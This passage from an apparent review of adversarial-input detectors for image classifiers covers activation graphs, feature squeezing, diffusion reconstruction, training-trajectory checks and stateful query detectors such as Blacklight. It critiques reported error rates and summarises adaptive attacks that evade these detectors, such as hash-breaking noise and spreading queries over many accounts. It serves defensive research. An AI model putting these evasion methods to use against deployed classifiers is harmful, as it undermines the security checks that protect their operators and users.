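Yun and colleagues' own detector needs no examples of attacks. It relies on the idea that an adversarial change stays small through most of the network and then grows sharply at a few layers. They compared clean images with altered versions across 12 combinations of data set and network, and used harmless alterations such as cropping to set a limit on how much a layer should amplify a change. At least one layer exceeded that limit in 87.5% of the attacked pairs and 3.6% of the harmless pairs.

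In use, the detector has no clean version of an input to compare it with, so it checks the input alone for signs of such a jump. Small networks trained on clean images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Reconstruction errors for clean images are fairly even across layers, while adversarial images often have one or two large errors. The recovery score multiplies the logarithm of the average error by a measure of how concentrated the errors are. If the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so greater concentration lowers the score instead of raising it.

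The detector computes another score by applying slight, learned transformations to the image and dividing the change in the network's output by the change in its activations. It then converts both scores to their ranks among clean inputs, maps the ranks onto a standard bell curve and adds the squares of the resulting values. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores count as suspicious as well as unusually high ones.

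To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender takes a separate set of clean inputs and sets the threshold at the score that about 5% of them exceed. After calibration on 5,000 clean images, the detector flagged 5.6% of 5,000 new ones. A lower rate needs more data, with at least 9,999 clean inputs required to guarantee one false alarm in 10,000. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score among them. The guarantee fails if the kind of clean input changes. Under severe shifts, the detector could flag too many clean inputs, but recalibrating on the new kind of data brought the rate back to about 5%.

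On CIFAR-10, the combined score reached an AUROC above 0.99 against the fast gradient sign method and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It reached 0.96 against Square, a query attack that alters random square patches. On ImageNet, it reached 0.98 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.91 against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Yun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. They used one version of PGD to try to change the class and lower the combined score at the same time, with r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as a failure if the classifier still gave the right answer or the detector raised an alarm.

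| Clean inputs flagged | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21–23% |
| 25% | 44–54% |
| 50% | 69–75% |

The ranges cover three settings of how much weight the attack gave to evading detection. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than three-quarters of the attacks fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. An existing attack designed to evade detectors was less effective, succeeding 66% of the time. The detector did much better on a classifier trained on adversarial inputs, where about 93% of attacks failed at the same false-positive rate.

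### Graphs of activations

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records how activity moves through the whole network by building a graph for each input. Each node represents a neuron or a group of related activations and stores summary figures, such as the mean activation and the share of zeros. The connections carry values derived from the network's weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, then learns to distinguish graphs of clean inputs from those of adversarial inputs. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the graphs had about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 connections.

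They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and one attack on each of two malware detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, when they trained and tested it on the same attack. But the perturbation size was as high as 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Changes that large can be easy to see, so these figures are weak evidence about subtle attacks.

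The 1% false-positive rate is also imprecise because each test used only 200 clean images. At that size, 1% means two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In another experiment, the researchers trained on attacks that used the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that did not, then did the reverse. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of just 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, which is too few to measure a 1% rate because a single false alarm is already 3.3%. On malware, they report perfect separation, which should mean catching 100% of adversarial inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, yet they report catching 0%. They attribute the zero to a problem with reading the ROC curve at extreme points.

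The method's speed is also uncertain. The text gives 15–25 milliseconds to extract a graph from the CIFAR-10 classifier, but the measured times are 16–21 seconds. At 16 seconds each, a million images would take one machine about 185 days. Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the method for offline investigation, which fits the slower figure. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and they acknowledge this gap.

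### Moving a detector to another network

A detector built on activations stops working properly when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network represents the same image with different numbers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is an attempt to keep part of the old detector. The detector condenses the activations at four stages of the classifier into four lists of 128 numbers. A small graph network then compares these lists and outputs the probability of an attack.

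Moving the detector to a new classifier involves freezing the graph network and training new modules that condense the new classifier's activations into the same format as the old one's. Another set of modules makes small corrections to the condensed activations, using the old classifier's activations for the same image as a reference. The owner must therefore keep running the old classifier on every input, which adds computation.

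They tested three transfers of the detector between networks on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (object photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). Every attack in the final test targeted both the classifier and the detector, with r = 8/255. Averaged over all conditions, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The advantage was largest on SVHN, at 0.938 against 0.819. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better on average, at 0.789 against 0.764.

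Without retraining, the old detector had an AUROC of 0.299, so it usually ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the networks. The attacks may also have contributed, since they were actively lowering the detector's score.

These tests are more demanding than those of NeuroTrace, but they don't hold the false-positive rate fixed. At a threshold of 0.5, the transferred detector was right 70.8% of the time. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to about 58%. A detector with those errors would be hard to use where attacks are rare. The attacks also used only one balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, so attacks with a different balance might work better.

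### Measuring power instead of activations

Sometimes the defender can't read the activations at all. A manufacturer may buy a classifier as a sealed program and install it on a small chip in its own device. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, use the chip's power consumption instead, since it varies with the data the chip processes. The method works as follows:

1. Put a small resistor in the power supply and record the voltage across it while the chip computes the classifier's last layer.
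2. Filter out everything except a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 MHz, where they found a consistent signal from the chip's activity.
3. For each class, keep one clean recording as a template and measure how strongly about 100 other clean recordings correlate with it.
4. For a new input, compute the correlation with the template of the class the classifier assigned. Raise an alarm if a t-test, which compares this value with the clean ones, gives a p-value below 0.00001.

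The tests used two chips with classifiers for digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The reported results for 318,400 tests were 40 missed attacks and no false alarms. The p-value threshold corresponds to a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

The published formula is inconsistent with the absence of false alarms. It divides the difference between the new correlation and the clean average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the clean correlations and n is their number. This divisor suits an average of n new recordings, but the detector tests only one, whose correlation varies by about s. With n = 100, a difference of 0.47s would trigger an alarm, and about 64% of clean inputs would exceed that. The software may use a different calculation.

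It is unclear how the version that runs entirely on the chip can apply the same filter. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires more than 52.5 million readings a second. The external equipment takes 105 million, but the chips' own converters take only about 5 million.

Paul and Zuzak also tried to show that unusual activations cause the unusual power use. They altered images of zeros so that the classifier labeled them as sixes, and found that the last layer's activations were far from the average for clean zeros. But activations for a clean six would also be far from that average. To show that the activations were adversarial, and not just typical of a six, they would need to compare them with activations for clean sixes.

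The experiment included an attacker who knew the detector and its threshold but used a very simple strategy, starting with a large alteration and reducing it until the alarm stopped. In all 500 trials of each attack, the classifier was right again by the time the alarm stopped. The attacker never searched for an alteration that would make the power signal look normal. Since the detector checks only the last layer, a stronger attacker could try to match that layer's activations to those of a clean input from the wrong class, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would work.

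## Comparing predictions on altered copies of an input

Another kind of detector compares a classifier's predictions on an input and on slightly altered copies of it. The defender only needs to be able to run the classifier and see its predictions, not inspect how it works inside. The copies might be blurred, have fewer colours or contain a little random noise. These alterations should not change the prediction for a clean photograph, since a slightly blurred dog still looks like a dog. An adversarial input depends on a precise pattern of small changes, so disturbing that pattern should change the prediction.

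### Squeezing out detail

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built the best-known detector of this kind. "Squeezing" means mapping many slightly different images to the same one. The detector works as follows:

1. Make a copy with fewer colour levels. To keep i bits per value, multiply each brightness between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, round to a whole number, and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1.
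2. Make a smoothed copy by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 × 2 pixels. For colour photographs, make another copy by averaging each small patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.
3. Classify the original and every copy. Each run gives a list of class probabilities.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This sum is the L1 distance, which ranges from 0 to 2.
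5. Take the largest distance and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

A classifier might give an adversarial image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and its smoothed copy (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). The L1 distance between them is 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.50. A clean image might go from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.93, 0.05, 0.02), a distance of only 0.04. The L1 distance is twice the probability that moves between classes, so smoothing the adversarial image moved 75% of the probability.

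Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits but 1.1402 for CIFAR-10, where 57% of the probability has to move between classes before the detector flags an image. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, describes a variant that flags any change in the predicted class. That variant would flag a clean image whose prediction moved from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), although the distance is only 0.04.

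These are the detection rates for attackers who did not know about the detector, leaving out failed attacks:

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Same method in repeated small steps | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| Carlini and Wagner, smallest Euclidean change | 100% | 100% | 92–100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fewest pixels | 91–94% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
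| All attacks tested | 98% | 85% | 86% |

Each attack had about 50 images or fewer, so a single image can shift a rate by two percentage points. Even so, the detector clearly did worst on colour photographs altered by the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, that method's images differed from their originals by an average Euclidean distance of 0.86, compared with about 0.3 for Carlini and Wagner's. After median smoothing, the classifier got 38% of the fast gradient sign images right, compared with 83–87% of the others. Squeezing seems to undo the smallest changes best, so an attacker could do better by making larger ones.

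### Why rounding works better on digits

Most pixels in a handwritten digit are almost black or almost white. A change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel from below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff at 0.5, so one-bit rounding erases most of the attack.

Colour photographs have many intermediate brightness values. Rounding to four bits leaves levels 1/15, or 0.067, apart. If brightness values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 (0.031) crosses into the next level about 47% of the time, and each crossing changes the rounded value by the full 0.067. The average change is 0.47 × 0.067 = 0.031, the same as before rounding. Rounding therefore scrambles the attacker's pattern without making it smaller on average. This can still restore the right answer, but less reliably than erasing the pattern would.

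### Clean inputs that change too

Median smoothing cut the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it changed the assigned class of at least 5.5% of them. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.4%. Smoothing probably changes the class most often for images that the classifier recognises by fine detail and for those that it already classifies with low confidence.

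Stronger squeezing changes predictions on clean images more, which makes adversarial images harder to detect. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to one bit per colour, the threshold that 5% of clean images exceed rose to 1.9997, almost the maximum of 2. For about one clean image in 20, the classifier had moved nearly all its probability to other classes. At that threshold, the detector caught only 1.3% of adversarial images. The defender needs a change strong enough to disrupt an attack but weak enough to preserve predictions on clean images, and the right strength depends on the data.

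### Learned filters and random noise

MagNet, which Meng and Chen introduced in 2017, compares the classifier's predictions before and after filtering, as feature squeezing does. Its filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. Unlike rounding and median smoothing, the autoencoder must be trained on data.

*KOALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) reran both detectors on CIFAR-10 with r = 2/255. Feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD images, 5% of fast gradient sign images and 14% of Carlini and Wagner's. MagNet caught 0%, 55% and 72% respectively. The paper doesn't give thresholds or false-positive rates for these two older detectors, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the detectors and how much from the set-up. Feature squeezing's 14% is especially hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' near-perfect detection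 of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) introduced a test that adds random noise to an image many times and measures how the logits change. Logits are the scores that the classifier turns into probabilities. For each class other than the predicted one, the test measures how much the noise narrows, on average, the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score. Suppose an adversarial image scores 6.0 for the wrong class and 5.0 for the true class, and its noisy copies average 4.5 and 5.2. The noise has shifted the difference by 1.7 in favour of the true class. If noise shifts the difference for a clean image by only 0.2, the test can distinguish the two images. The test can also suggest the correct class, because noise tends to push an adversarial image back towards it. On CIFAR-10, the standardised shifts separated clean from adversarial images well.

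The noise test can work only where the network curves so that the wrong class occupies a small region around the adversarial input. In a linear classifier, random noise raises each score as often as it lowers it, so the average shift is zero for both clean and adversarial inputs.

Only particular attacks have that property, and an attacker can design one that doesn't. In the earlier linear example, random changes had only about a thirtieth of the attack's effect, so noise would almost never reverse it. Against a neural network, the attacker can look for an input that gets the same wrong answer on the original, the blurred copy and the noisy copies. Such an input still fits the definition of an adversarial input. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that attackers with full knowledge broke the noise test by using a specially designed objective, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes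 another attempt to bypass it.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee detection of such attacks, but argued that an attack is much harder when it must fool several squeezers at once. Squeezing alone, without comparing predictions, would be easier to exploit. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, making an image that looks plain grey to a person but that one-bit rounding would turn into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. Comparing predictions helps because the classifier would probably give very different predictions for the grey image and its rounded copy.

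### Reconstructing the input with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can act as a much more powerful filter than an autoencoder. *DiffDefense* (2023) reconstructs an input with a diffusion model and uses the reconstruction error as the suspicion score. After the same number of iterations, clean images had much smaller errors than adversarial ones. The AUROC was between 0.99 and 1 for five attacks, including PGD, AutoAttack and Square. For two others, it varied with the number of diffusion steps.

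Unlike feature squeezing, which compares predictions, this score compares images. The diffusion model learned from the same data as the classifier, so a clean photograph from an unfamiliar camera might also be hard to reconstruct.

*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) instead trains an ordinary two-class classifier to separate reconstructed clean images from reconstructed adversarial ones. To reconstruct an image, it runs the diffusion process backwards to turn the image into noise, then forwards to turn the noise back into an image. The classifier needs examples of attacks for training, so it may miss new kinds, as detectors trained on activations did.

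Reconstruction error may also be easy to manipulate. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that imperceptible changes to an image could drastically shift its diffusion reconstruction. The study tested detectors of AI-generated images, not of adversarial inputs, but they relied on the same kind of error. Attackers with full knowledge made them ineffective, and neither training on adversarial inputs nor cleaning the images with a diffusion model solved the problem. To evade DiffDefense, an attacker would have to lower the error while still fooling the classifier, which may be harder.

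### Altering the network instead of the input

A defender can also leave the input unchanged and compare the predictions of slightly different networks. Feinman and colleagues' dropout score does this by switching off random units. TRAIT, the detector that Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, uses earlier versions of the same classifier, saved from each epoch, or pass through the training data. These copies are normally thrown away.

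TRAIT runs an unaltered input through all the copies of the network saved during training and uses cross-entropy loss to measure how far each copy's prediction is from the final network's. If the final network is practically certain of a class, a copy that gives that class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One network compresses the sequence of losses over the course of training, a Fourier transform breaks the result into frequencies, and another network learns the region where clean inputs fall. TRAIT flags anything outside that region, so it needs no examples of attacks.

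At a 1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, TRAIT caught 98.3% of fast gradient sign images and 97.5% of PGD images. It also caught more than 95% of attacks on speech, text and temperature forecasts at the same false-positive rate. The researchers calibrated TRAIT only on clean inputs that the classifier got right, so the 23% of STL-10 images that the classifier got wrong could trigger additional false alarms.

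The method is also sensitive to how it represents the data. Without the Fourier transform, detection of one attack fell from 97.9% to 43.2%. The transform adds no information, so the drop must come from the final network handling the untransformed data less well.

In the adaptive test, the attacker had all the saved copies and tried to make the adversarial image's sequence of losses match that of its clean original. Under a strict similarity limit, only 3.3% of attacks fooled the classifier, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of the adversarial images while flagging 2.4% of clean ones. These results may overstate TRAIT's robustness, because the attack was based on the fast gradient sign method, which is poorly suited to balancing two aims. The attacker's goal was also harder than necessary, since an adversarial image can evade TRAIT by producing a sequence typical of any clean image.

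Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a detector that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018. AmI compares a face-recognition network's predictions with those of an altered copy of the network. It finds the neurons linked to features people understand, such as the eyes and nose, then strengthens those neurons in the copy and weakens the rest. If the two networks name different people, AmI flags the input, on the assumption that the original network relied on something other than those features.

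Ma and Ye could not reproduce AmI's published results with the default settings. For one attack that places a patch on the image, AmI caught 19% of adversarial images, not the 97% reported in the original paper. They matched the published rates exactly only by choosing a different value for almost every attack for the setting that controls how much the copy strengthens its neurons. By the formula, a neuron five standard deviations above the minimum is multiplied by 1.23 at the default value of 60 and by 1.78 at a value of 5. A lower value makes the copy less like the original model, so their predictions differ more often on every kind of input.

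At a value of 5, AmI caught all 1,320 inputs from Carlini and Wagner's attack that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still recognised correctly. Ma and Ye count those 5,385 as benign, although they are failed attacks, so the false-alarm rate for untouched photographs could be different. At the default value, AmI flagged only 10 of 4,251 failed attacks. The test at the default value covered fewer inputs, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that the high detection rate came largely from flagging almost everything. Ma and Ye also note that the original evaluation included only adversarial inputs, so it could not measure false alarms.

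### Two distance measures on the same features

KoALA, the detector in Li and Shoukry's paper, also looks for disagreement. It classifies a single set of features in two ways and raises an alarm if the answers differ, without using altered copies of the input or additional networks.

The features come from the network's second-to-last layer, rescaled to sum to 1. Each class has a prototype, which for CIFAR-10 is the average of its training images' features. KoALA uses two measures to find the prototype c nearest to the input's features p. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/pᵢ), which is meant to respond to small changes across many features. The other counts the features whose difference from the prototype exceeds 0.75 times the average difference, and is meant to respond to large changes in a few features.

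With four features, an input at (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) shows how they can disagree:

| Prototype | KL divergence | Features counted as different |
|---|---|---|
| A: (0.34, 0.36, 0.14, 0.16) | 0.036 | 4 |
| B: (0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.117 | 2 |

The KL divergence selects A and the count selects B, so KoALA would flag this input. To make such disagreements rare on clean images, Li and Shoukry fine-tune the network so that both measures tend to select the correct class.

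They also claim a mathematical guarantee that no attack can push both measures to the wrong class if the prototypes are far enough apart and the change in the features is small enough. The published proof has a gap. It multiplies both sides of the inequality ln(1 + t) ≤ t by the difference between two prototypes at each feature. Each prototype's values add up to 1, so that difference must be negative for some features, and there the inequality reverses.

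In the experiments, KoALA made no errors on images that met the theorem's conditions, but these were 67% of the test images from CIFAR-10 and only 10% of those from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The conditions require both measures to classify the clean image correctly, so by definition KoALA raises no false alarms on these images.

Li and Shoukry report that at r = 2/255, across all images, KoALA caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 85% on Tiny-ImageNet. Those figures count an attacked image as caught if the classifier still classifies it correctly, even without an alarm. A separate CIFAR-10 comparison, which they describe as counting only flagged images, gives 64% to 66%.

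The false-alarm rate is harder to determine. Li and Shoukry count 260 of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 2,206 of 5,000 clean Tiny-ImageNet images as false positives, but these counts include images that KoALA misclassified without raising an alarm, so the false-positive rates are at most 5.2% and 44%. Elsewhere, the clean accuracy for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 detector is 85.0% or 74.5%, which would allow false-positive rates of up to 15% or 26%. Even a rate of 5.2% would be too high where attacks are rare.

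### The cost in extra runs

Comparing predictions usually means running the classifier more than once per input:

| Detector | Extra runs per input |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 2 |
| Feature squeezing, colour photographs | 3 |
| Noise test | 1 for each noisy copy |
| AmI | 1, on the altered network |
| TRAIT, CIFAR-10 | 103, or 10 using only the earliest copies |
| KoALA | none |

KoALA's two distance measures increased the time to process a batch of 128 images from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds on the smaller of its two networks. Diffusion-based detectors are harder to compare because their extra computation is in the diffusion model, which may need many steps to reconstruct one image.

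For TRAIT, Gao, Peng and colleagues put the added delay at 28.5%, assuming that all the saved copies run at the same time as the classifier. On a single processor the copies would have to run one after another, so the 104 saved copies of another CIFAR-10 network would take about 49 milliseconds at the measured 0.47 milliseconds per run. Using only the first ten copies of the original network cuts the computation by about 90% and still detects 95.1% of PGD images at a 1% false-positive rate. Ten extra runs could still take far too long on encrypted inputs, because even one run is slow.

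## Spotting an attack in a series of queries

A query attack sends the classifier many near-copies of one image. The copies either carry slightly different noise, which lets the attacker estimate a gradient, or move in small steps along the boundary between two classes. No single copy needs to look odd, but ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-identical pictures, so a detector that stores earlier queries can detect the attack while it is still going on. Researchers call this stateful detection because the result depends on past queries as well as the current one.

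### A history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial inputs. It works as follows:

1. Encode each query as 256 numbers, using a small neural network. Training teaches this encoder to give similar numbers to an image and to its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and different numbers to different images.
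2. Store the numbers in a history for the user's account.
3. Find the 50 stored queries nearest to the new one and average their Euclidean distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, raise an alarm, clear the history and close the account.

They set the threshold so that, if someone sent all the CIFAR-10 training images in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them.

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. An attack that follows the class boundary took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, almost the maximum. Since each alarm closes an account, the attacker would need about 288 accounts to make one adversarial image.

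Chen and colleagues also tried to disguise the queries. The most successful disguise used a network trained to make copies of a query look different while keeping their class. It reduced the number of alarms to 97 in 13,400 queries, about 37% of the maximum possible.

### Fingerprints made of hashes

Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who can easily open more. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore kept one history for all users and rejected every suspicious query. Comparing each query with everyone's earlier ones has to be fast, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the steps are:

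1. Sort each brightness value, from 0 to 255, into a band 50 levels wide. This leaves six possible values.
2. Write the picture's 3,072 values in a row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. There are 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
3. Hash each window together with a salt, a random value that the defender keeps secret. A hash function turns data into a random-looking number of fixed length, and any change to the data gives an unrelated number.
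4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Near-copies share most of their windows and therefore most of their top hashes. Moving one value into another band changes at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, which replaces an average of only a third of a hash in the fingerprint.

Blacklight catches the small steps of an attacker's search, but it catches the final image only if that image resembles a recent step. One common attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If brightness values are spread evenly within their bands, this noise moves about 0.4% of them into another band. About 92% of the windows stay intact, so roughly 46 of the 50 hashes still match. A change of 0.05 in every value, the most that several attacks in the tests could make, moves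 about 26% of the values into another band and leaves only 0.3% of the windows intact. The final adversarial image may therefore share no hashes with the original.

Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10. The success rates are for attackers who continued after being detected:

| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | First alarm, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
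|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (estimates gradients from confidences) | 1.8% | 98.4% | query 2 | 97% | 0% |
| NES using labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | query 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary (walks along the class boundary) | 1.0% | 68.8% | query 28 | 82% | 0% |
| ECO (searches without gradients) | 1.8% | 99.6% | query 2 | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump (boundary walk with gradient estimates) | 1.7% | 96.4% | query 6 | 100% | 0% |

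The low figures for the older detector mostly reflect its rule for raising alarms. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that a detector that judges queries in groups of 51 can never flag more than 2% of the queries. The older detector's designers expected the first alarm to end the attack.

Blacklight also detected every attack on digits, road signs and ImageNet photographs, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when it rejected the queries it detected. The result for digits is weaker evidence, because four of the five attacks usually failed to finish in 100,000 queries even without Blacklight. To imitate more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only 10 queries from each recorded CIFAR-10 search. Blacklight still detected 91% to 100% of these shortened searches for three attacks, but only 48% for Boundary and 31% for label-only NES.

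### False alarms from ordinary users

Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.1%. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.2%, measured on about a million small photographs. A larger store gives each clean query more chances to match an entry, which may explain part of the difference.

The base rate is more favorable for these detectors than for those that look for a single adversarial input, because one attack produces many queries. The median HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10 took 957 queries. If one such attack were hidden among 1,000,000 queries, Blacklight would flag about 923 of the attacker's queries and, at a 0.2% false-positive rate, about 2,000 clean ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be real.

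These rates assume that clean queries are unrelated, but many are similar, such as the nearly identical pictures a fixed camera sends all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on streams with 7,000 clean queries, including 2,000 camera stills. With its standard settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 31% of clean queries in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42% in the ImageNet tests, mostly because of the stills. Tuning removed the false alarms but cut detection to 67% and 54% of attack queries, respectively.

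If an honest client's connection fails and its software sends the same picture again, Blacklight rejects the second query because the two fingerprints are identical. The service could instead return its earlier answer, and an attacker would learn nothing new from it.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

Li and colleagues tested attackers who added noise to their queries or rotated and shifted them. Some of these attacks succeeded when nothing rejected their queries, but Blacklight detected all the successful ones. Feng and colleagues designed stronger adaptive attacks. When a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one and can use this to choose later queries. Feng and colleagues tested four detectors, including Blacklight, Chen and colleagues' detector and PIHA, which hashes a blurred version of the image's colours. Three of the four reject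 queries, and against each of them, on every data set, at least one adaptive attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The detectors forced attackers to make more queries. NES typically took about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, while the adaptive version took about 1,500 against Blacklight. But Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost only $1 to $18 at commercial prices. Loosening Blacklight's definition of a match raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

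*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports evading Blacklight because randomness in the attack keeps the fingerprints from matching.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved limits on what such detectors can achieve. Their simplest model rounds each feature of a query to the nearest whole number and flags the query if the result equals that of an earlier one. Clean images cluster around different whole numbers. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to an image. If p is the chance that the noise carries an image from the centre of its cell into another cell, and f is the false-positive rate, then

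detection rate ≤ 1 − p(1 − f)

With one feature, β = 0.25 gives p = 4.6%, and at f = 1% the detector can catch at most 95.5% of the noisy queries. Doubling the noise raises p to 31.7% and lowers the limit to 68.6%. Reducing the false-positive rate to zero would then lower the limit only to 68.3%, so in this model the size of the noise affects the limit far more than the false-positive rate does.

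The published formula for several features gives a looser limit than necessary because it uses the chance that every feature leaves its cell, although one feature leaving is enough to avoid a match. With ten features, β = 0.25 and f = 1%, the published limit is almost 100%, while the correct calculation gives 63%.

Hooda and colleagues also proved a limit for more general features, but it matters only when the noise is about as large as the distance between unrelated clean images. Noise of 0.01 in each value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 0.55. Two clean images that differ by 0.25 in every value are 13.9 apart, so the theorem rules out almost nothing in this case.

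In experiments on up to a million images, Hooda and colleagues found that catching more noisy queries always meant flagging more clean ones, and that larger noise made this trade-off worse. Larger noise also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of the gradient, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest that attacks can often succeed despite the poorer estimate.

### Judging the whole sequence

Several later designs respond to these attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) measures similarity with CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder. It detected six of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to 0%, compared with 37% to 100% against Blacklight and PIHA. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines the whole sequence of queries, on the argument that an attacker can make individual queries look unrelated but can't hide the pattern of the search. For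 malware, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that at most about 18% of query attacks evaded its detector, compared with 60% or more in most cases for earlier stateful detectors.

Lee, Fang and Chang's detector looks for a pattern in the classifier's answers to similar queries. It collects these queries using hashes like Blacklight's, but with secret, random rounding so that an attacker can't easily learn what counts as a match. Once it has at least 15 queries, it lists the probability that the classifier gave to one class in each answer and uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether values depend on earlier ones. They should in an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on previous answers.

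On the streams with camera stills, this detector caught practically all the attack queries. It flagged no clean queries in the CIFAR-10 tests and 6% on average in the ImageNet tests. However, the researchers had shuffled the stills, which removes any dependence over time. In a real recording, clouds or nightfall could make the probabilities drift as an attack does, causing false alarms. A separate test on 100 sequences of successive stills is better evidence. It produced no false alarms, though with only 100 sequences the true rate could still be about 3%.

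A detector that waits for 15 similar queries also misses attacks that succeed with fewer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, an unmodified Square attack got past PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, using three queries on average.

### Many accounts, or a copy of the model

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) observes that early stateful detectors assumed the defender could link queries to one person working alone. Feng and colleagues broke Chen and colleagues' detector by spreading ordinary attacks over 2 to 21 accounts, far fewer than the 82 or more in the original tests. Their attacks needed only 67 to 1,063 queries each, partly because some used the classifier's confidence scores or counted any wrong class as a success. A shared store like Blacklight's removes the advantage of extra accounts, but it has to hold every user's data together.

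Neither kind of store helps when the attacker prepares the input on another model and sends only the finished input. The attacker may need queries to build a copy of the classifier, but these can be varied, ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector can't detect such attacks, and suggested also training the classifier on adversarial inputs made with several other networks. This training cut their CIFAR-10 classifier's error on transferred fast gradient sign images from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised its error on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

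Chen and colleagues also point out that an attacker who doesn't care which image fools the classifier needs no search. A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one in every 13 ordinary images.

### What the stored fingerprints reveal

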